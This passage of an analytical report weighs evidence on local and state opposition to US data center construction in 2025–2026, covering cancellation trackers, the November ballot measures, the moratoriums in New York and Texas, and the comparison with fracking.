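Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Data Center Watch sells its full data. Its report on the second quarter of 2025 cost $2,500, and the price of its project-level data for early 2026 is available on request. Its owner, 10a Labs, does research for AI and technology companies. Data Center Watch describes its work as "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan", and there is no evidence that it inflates its figures. But a firm that sells reports on political risk benefits when clients think the risk is serious, which is a good reason to compare its numbers with another source's.

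### Independent counts

Heatmap Pro, a research service that counts only cancellations, found two that followed local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reported that the 25 projects would have drawn at least 4,700 MW. Data Center Watch listed 48 blocked or delayed projects in 2025. If the two lists covered roughly the same projects, about half of those 48 were canceled outright.

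Developers and officials canceled at least $260 billion of data center projects after sustained local opposition in the first nine months of 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About $130 billion of that came in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. About half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were canceled. Heatmap calls its total a likely undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. The total also leaves out some projects stalled by statewide pauses.

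Subtracting the third quarter leaves about $130 billion in cancellations for the first half of 2026. Data Center Watch counted $198 billion of blocked and delayed projects in the same period. Cancellations would then be about two-thirds of the disrupted value, compared with 28 percent in the first report. The comparison is rough because the two firms may value the same campus differently.

A separate count from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, shows how uncertain the dollar figures are. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae valued them at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the same three months. One or two very large campuses that appear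 on only one list could explain most of the gap. Johnson also gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a slip for $271 billion.

Of the 16 canceled projects Relae counted, local governments formally denied seven and ruled out four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Because officials made the decision in 11 cases, it is harder to dismiss the cancellations as developers blaming local opposition for projects that were already failing.

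All three trackers recorded more disruption in 2026, by number, dollar value or both, than in either the same part of 2025 or the whole of that year. Their dollar totals may be off by a factor of two, but it is very unlikely that all three are wrong that disruption increased.

### The November ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests on data centers, according to the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved a restriction or a statement of opposition in 27 contests and defeated a measure that favored data centers in the other 13.

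| What the measure would do | Contests | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Passed |
| Ban most or only large data centers | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Apply zoning to unzoned land | 2 | Ohio | Passed |
| Require voters' approval of certain large projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Passed |
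| Require financial guarantees | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Failed |
| Rezone land so that data centers could be built | 4 | Ohio | Failed |
| Allow data centers in a particular area | 1 | Nevada | Failed |
| Uphold terms for talks with a data center company | 1 | Ohio | Failed |
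| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

The last row is the exception. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. That was a loss for people who wanted more control, but it was not quite a vote for a data center.

Some of the measures are much stronger than others. The nine advisory votes are not binding, but Grove City, Ohio, will require voters' approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day, which would cover almost any large data center.

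Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, including four separate rezonings in one city, Wilmington, so the results do not represent 41 different towns. News reports count Ohio's full bans differently. Ballotpedia lists three and classes eight others as partial because they have narrow exceptions or cover only large data centers. Counting those eight as full bans would bring the total to 11.

Voters had also favored limits in all six local contests earlier in the year. More votes were due in December, two on bonds for data centers in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one on a ban in Mandan, North Dakota.

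These results are impressive, but the places that hold such votes are not typical. A question reaches the ballot only if residents collect signatures or officials decide to put it there, and both are more likely where a project has already made people angry. Campaigners also have little reason to gather signatures for a vote they expect to lose. In many places, state law gives residents no way to force a local vote. None of the 41 contests took place in Virginia, Georgia or Texas, where developers are building a great deal.

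Opponents could have won 40 of 41 contests without near-unanimous support. If 60 percent of voters in every town opposed data centers, opponents would win every contest. The result is still better evidence than a petition, because people who liked data centers could vote too. Opponents also did not win just because of who wrote the question, since they won both when a "yes" restricted data centers and when a "yes" allowed them.

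### What is still being built

While opponents were winning these votes, construction kept growing. Spending on data center buildings reached an annual pace of more than $75 billion in July 2026, nearly 60 percent above a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Axios (2026). Heatmap News reports that the largest technology companies are expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI this year.

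Heatmap's $260 billion in cancellations and that $800 billion measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that opponents have stopped almost a third of the boom. The $800 billion is one year's spending, some of it abroad, while the announced value of a cancelled project covers everything the developer hoped to spend on a US site over many years. The Census figure is narrower still, because it covers only the building shells, not the servers and chips.

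Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer announces a $12 billion campus to be built evenly over six years, including $3 billion for the shells. If a county rejects it, a tracker adds $12 billion to that quarter's losses, while the companies' spending falls by $2 billion a year and the Census figure by only $500 million a year. Both declines would be smaller if the developer spent the money elsewhere, as many will.

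Comparing announced projects with other announced projects is fairer. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* reports 3,146 US projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations in Heatmap's data equal roughly 9 percent of that value. The 120 projects that Data Center Watch counted in the first half of 2026 equal less than 4 percent of the 3,146, and some of those were only delayed. These comparisons are still rough because each firm chooses its projects differently, and many of the 3,146 will fail for reasons other than opposition.

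The losses in 2025 were smaller when measured in power. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that planned US projects totaled 241,000 MW by the end of that year, with a third in active development, CIO Dive reported. Heatmap counted 4,700 MW canceled in 2025, which was about 2 percent of the planned total, or 6 percent of the third in active development. Additions to the planned total fell by half in the last quarter of the year, but Wood Mackenzie attributed this to waits for grid connections and a shift toward finishing existing plans.

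Opponents also lose fights over very large projects. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but that construction began weeks later.

### Are opponents stopping only the weakest projects?

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that cancellations have barely affected the real supply of data centers. In the six months before June 2026, their forecast of the capacity the biggest companies would build for themselves by the end of the year changed by about 1 percent, and their forecast for rented capacity changed by less than 5 percent. They found that most of the canceled projects had no equipment on order, no grid agreement and no chance of opening in 2026.

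Stopping a few projects may change very little, because developers have proposed far more than anyone can build. By April, Texas's grid operator was assessing more than 410,000 MW of requests from large users, most of them data centers, in a state whose record demand is about 85,000 MW. Moratoriums can also have little effect on the industry. Knuhtsen and colleagues looked at four Indiana counties that had adopted one and found no data centers there and nothing planned beyond an early stage. That weakens Engelfried's use of local moratoriums as a measure of victory, although Seattle's pause did hold back developers who had already approached the city's utility.

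Opposition occasionally hurts a well-funded project. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus planned for the software company Oracle, needed air permits for its gas turbines. The state received about 7,155 comments, ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July. The developer then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators demanded a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. Local opposition slowed each step, but the lack of a pipeline caused most of the delay.

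SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, and a good deal of the article mocks rival forecasts. Its main point is still persuasive for 2026, but much less so for later years. By the firm's own estimate, a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so nearly everything opening in 2026 got its site and most of its approvals before the movement was large. A campus that lost its rezoning this summer might not have opened until 2029 or 2030, so steady forecasts for 2026 and rising construction spending can't show whether losing it will hurt the industry.

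Residents take a speculative project as seriously as a solid one because they usually cannot tell which kind it is while they still have a good chance of stopping it. They may therefore spend many evenings fighting data centers that nobody would have built.

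## Was New York's vote a turning point?

State policy on data centers changed sharply in the second half of 2026, but there is little evidence that New York's June vote caused the change. Texas paused large projects in August for its own reasons, and much of the shift elsewhere had begun before June. The vote's clearest effect was in New York.

In the version that Truthdig published, Engelfried claimed only that the vote "seems like a turning point" to activists across the country, though no activist in the article uses that phrase.

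If the vote was a turning point, it should have helped persuade other states to copy it, governors to change their positions, or developers to change their plans. New York's influence is the hardest part to establish, because a governor who pauses data centers in August may be responding to angry towns at home rather than to New York's bill.

### What was already under way

Legislators across the country introduced more than 200 bills on data centers in 2025 and enacted over 40 of them, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). These covered siting, energy use, tax incentives and environmental standards.

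By June 8, 2026, 14 states had considered a moratorium, but only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed one. The Rockefeller Institute of Government listed the other 12 bills as "introduced", although some had effectively died. In Virginia, a Democrat from Loudoun County, the center of the industry, proposed a pause, but the bill effectively died in the 2026 session, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. Opponents of a South Dakota bill argued that a statewide moratorium would improperly limit local governments. Legislators there instead passed a law that prevents the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban data centers.

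Maine came closest to enacting the first state moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have paused data centers of more than 20 MW until November 2027, about 18 months. The sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, argued that a project has a "regional and statewide impact" and noted that several projects had surfaced only after she proposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24 because it had no exemption for the former mill site in Jay. The veto stood.

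With that exemption, Maine would probably have had a statewide moratorium before New York's legislators voted. A week after the veto, the law firm McGuireWoods warned developers in *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026) that Maine had given other states "a concrete legislative template". It listed New York among the states considering restrictions, which suggests that the industry's lawyers saw New York as following Maine.

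Earlier in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a nationwide pause on new data centers. It would have ended only after Congress passed broad AI safety legislation on subjects from civil rights to consumer protection, Axios reported. Unlike New York's one-year pause, it could have lasted indefinitely if Congress did not pass that legislation.

Governors of both parties were also changing course. *The new politics of data centers* (Miller, 2026) described governors in Texas, Illinois, Utah and Pennsylvania who had once promoted data centers and were now imposing conditions on them. Miller wrote it about a week after the New York vote, too soon for four states to have developed new policies in response.

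### Which states have acted since June

Texas is the only other state reported to have imposed a statewide pause. Other states have mostly changed what data centers pay or the conditions they must meet.

| State | Step taken or proposed | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor's order, July 14 | Pause on some state permits |
| Texas | Governor's orders, August 3 and September 21 | Pause on grid connections, then on state environmental permits |
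| New Jersey | Law signed July 7 | Separate electricity rates, no pause |
| Pennsylvania | Governor's measures, August | New conditions and an end to priority permitting, no pause |
| Maryland | Governor's plan, September | Proposed rules, no pause |
| New Hampshire | Governor's proposal for the 2027 budget | Temporary pause on construction, not yet adopted |

Pennsylvania's Governor Josh Shapiro stopped giving data centers priority for permits, Fortune (2026) reported. Maryland's Governor Wes Moore proposed regulations but not a pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*). Both governors acted after New York, but neither adopted a moratorium, the main feature of New York's bill.

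The number of states with moratorium bills barely changed over the summer. North Dakota Legislature (2026), a background memo for legislators written soon after New York's vote, reported 15, and McGuireWoods reported "at least 15" in August. This is only weak evidence that New York's vote had little influence, because most legislatures had finished their regular sessions by June.

Local pauses are far more common. More than 100 local governments had adopted bans or other restrictions by August, according to McGuireWoods. Some came soon after New York's vote but had separate origins, such as Seattle's moratorium, which came five days later and grew out of a local campaign.

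### How Texas paused data centers

The Texas pause resulted from several steps by Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for reelection. In June he told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure that serves them. On August 3 he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection. Developers had to disclose their electricity and water use, tax breaks, owners and effects on nearby communities. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

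The pause was less complete in practice. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, stopped approving power for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explained that regulators let ERCOT keep processing large projects during the audit. A developer could continue with the paperwork for a new 200 MW site but could not switch it on.

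On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audits were done. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, linked the decision to anger in Texas communities before the November election. But two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. The agency then suspended the permits it had issued since the order and shut down its automatic filing system, according to Sundeen (2026), in *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits*.

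A pause in Texas matters much more to the industry than one in New York. Texas has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). But the Texas pause may be shorter. In August, ERCOT was aiming to deliver its audit report on December 10, according to Utility Dive. New York's study is still at an early stage.

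Abbott ordered the grid pause 20 days after Hochul signed her order. His stated reasons were costs, water and the grid, all of which were already issues in Texas before New York acted. He may have noticed from her order that a governor could stop projects through state agencies without waiting for legislators, but he had already used the same method in June to change what data centers pay.

### Who credits New York?

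Hochul, who had ruled out a moratorium in May, is the clearest example of a governor who changed position after the vote. She told ABC News that New York had 30 pending applications and that the scale of the projects had helped convince her, Campbell reported. She did not mention the Legislature in that explanation, but its vote probably influenced her more than she acknowledged. It had left her with a popular bill to sign or veto, and she adopted the bill's main idea within six weeks.

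Most claims about New York's influence outside the state have been predictions. Senator Gonzalez told Axios that the governor's order would "certainly support" other governors considering similar proposals. Sanders said that an idea once called "radical" was becoming reality. Industry advocates feared that New York would embolden Democrats elsewhere, according to Long and Webb's *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026). In *New York’s AI Data Center Moratorium*, Foley & Lardner called the pause a "potential turning point" but expected little immediate effect on national growth.

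The North Dakota memo has a more direct link to New York because it describes that state's bill and the study it would require. The memo shows that North Dakota legislators were told about the bill, but not that they plan to copy it.

There are no reports of another governor naming New York as the reason for a pause, but New York could have influenced governors who didn't say so. A Texas Republican, for example, would gain nothing by crediting Democrats in Albany. The wording of future bills may be better evidence. A bill that combined a one-year pause with New York's host-community payments and wage rules would be strong evidence of New York's influence. A 20 MW threshold would prove little, because Maine's bill had one too.

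No developer has publicly said that New York's vote changed its plans in another state. Investors have paid more attention to Texas. After the November election, Morgan Stanley listed the developers most exposed there, including MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital and Galaxy Digital, Bickerton reported. A study by the investment firm Baird found that any moratorium could hurt the cloud computing companies Oracle and CoreWeave.

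### What is planned for 2027

The November election may matter more than what New York did in June. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* that, of the 34 governors whose victories were clear by November 4, 12 support a ban or moratorium and another 20 support regulation without a pause. The only Republican among the 12 is Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who proposed the pause in her state's budget.

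In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) used Cleanview's project data to estimate how much planned construction these governors could pause. The 41 percent is the share they could pause rather than the share they are likely to stop, and Thomas does not expect the election results to end the boom. Some of the promises are also vague. In *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes the winners in Texas, Georgia and Ohio as having promised to "reexamine" data center expansion. That could mean anything from a moratorium to a review of tax breaks.

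Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, has made one of the firmest commitments. She promised to halt new permits immediately until the Texas Legislature passes protections for residents. She wants data center companies to use union labor, give up non-disclosure agreements and prove that households will not pay more for electricity or water. She would also end the industry's subsidies. Her pause would continue if legislators did nothing, which would give a legislature that wanted data centers a reason to negotiate. But the plan depends on how far a governor can direct state agencies, and developers could challenge it in court.

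Like Abbott, Hinojosa campaigned on conditions in Texas. She complained that data centers were "guzzling up all our water" while residents had no say.

Legislators will have to reintroduce most of the moratorium bills that did not pass in 2026, because many two-year legislative terms are ending. In Washington State, a new coalition plans to propose a set of data center bills in the next session. Activists announced it on June 9, the day Seattle passed its moratorium.

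A nationwide pause remains unlikely even though Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Data Center Watch found that 61 of 393 winning congressional candidates supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government. Only 57 of them won House seats, about a quarter of the 218 votes needed to pass a bill there, and some may support only local pauses. President Trump could also veto a national pause. Congress is more likely to agree on who pays for electricity and grid equipment, since proposals on that issue have support in both parties.

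### The comparison with fracking

Engelfried compared the data center boom with fracking, the use of high-pressure fluid to break rock and release oil or gas. Fracking spread quickly in the 2010s, and communities eventually won bans in some states and localities. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Engelfried that the two booms felt "eerily similar".

New York's experience with fracking shows how a temporary pause can become permanent. In 2008, Governor David Paterson ordered the state to expand its generic environmental impact statement on gas drilling to cover large-scale fracking. DEC issued no permits for it during the study, which took more than six years. Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban in December 2014, and legislators wrote it into law in 2020. Hochul's pause on data centers also lasts until the state finishes a generic statement, so developers have some reason to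 doubt that it will end in a year.

But few other states banned fracking. Vermont had already done so in 2012, when it had almost no gas to drill. Maryland followed in 2017 and Washington in 2019. Texas and Pennsylvania, the two largest gas producers, kept drilling, and national production rose. If data centers followed the same pattern, New York's vote could change the state for decades and still have little effect on the industry.

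The comparison fails because of geography, as Engelfried recognized. Companies can drill for gas only where the rock contains it, so most states had little to ban. They can build data centers almost anywhere, which gives many more states a reason to act. But developers can also take their projects to another state, which makes one state's pause less effective, and governors who fear losing that investment may hesitate to follow New York.

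Engelfried also argued that people see energy as a necessity but find the benefits of AI less clear. That may be true of AI training, but data centers also handle banking and video streaming, which people are much more willing to support.

Money may be a more important difference. Fracking companies paid royalties to many landowners who held gas rights, which gave those landowners good reason to defend fracking. A data center developer pays whoever sells the site, and most neighbors gain only through local taxes. This may help explain why Texas, which in 2015 barred its cities from banning fracking, was the second state to pause data centers.
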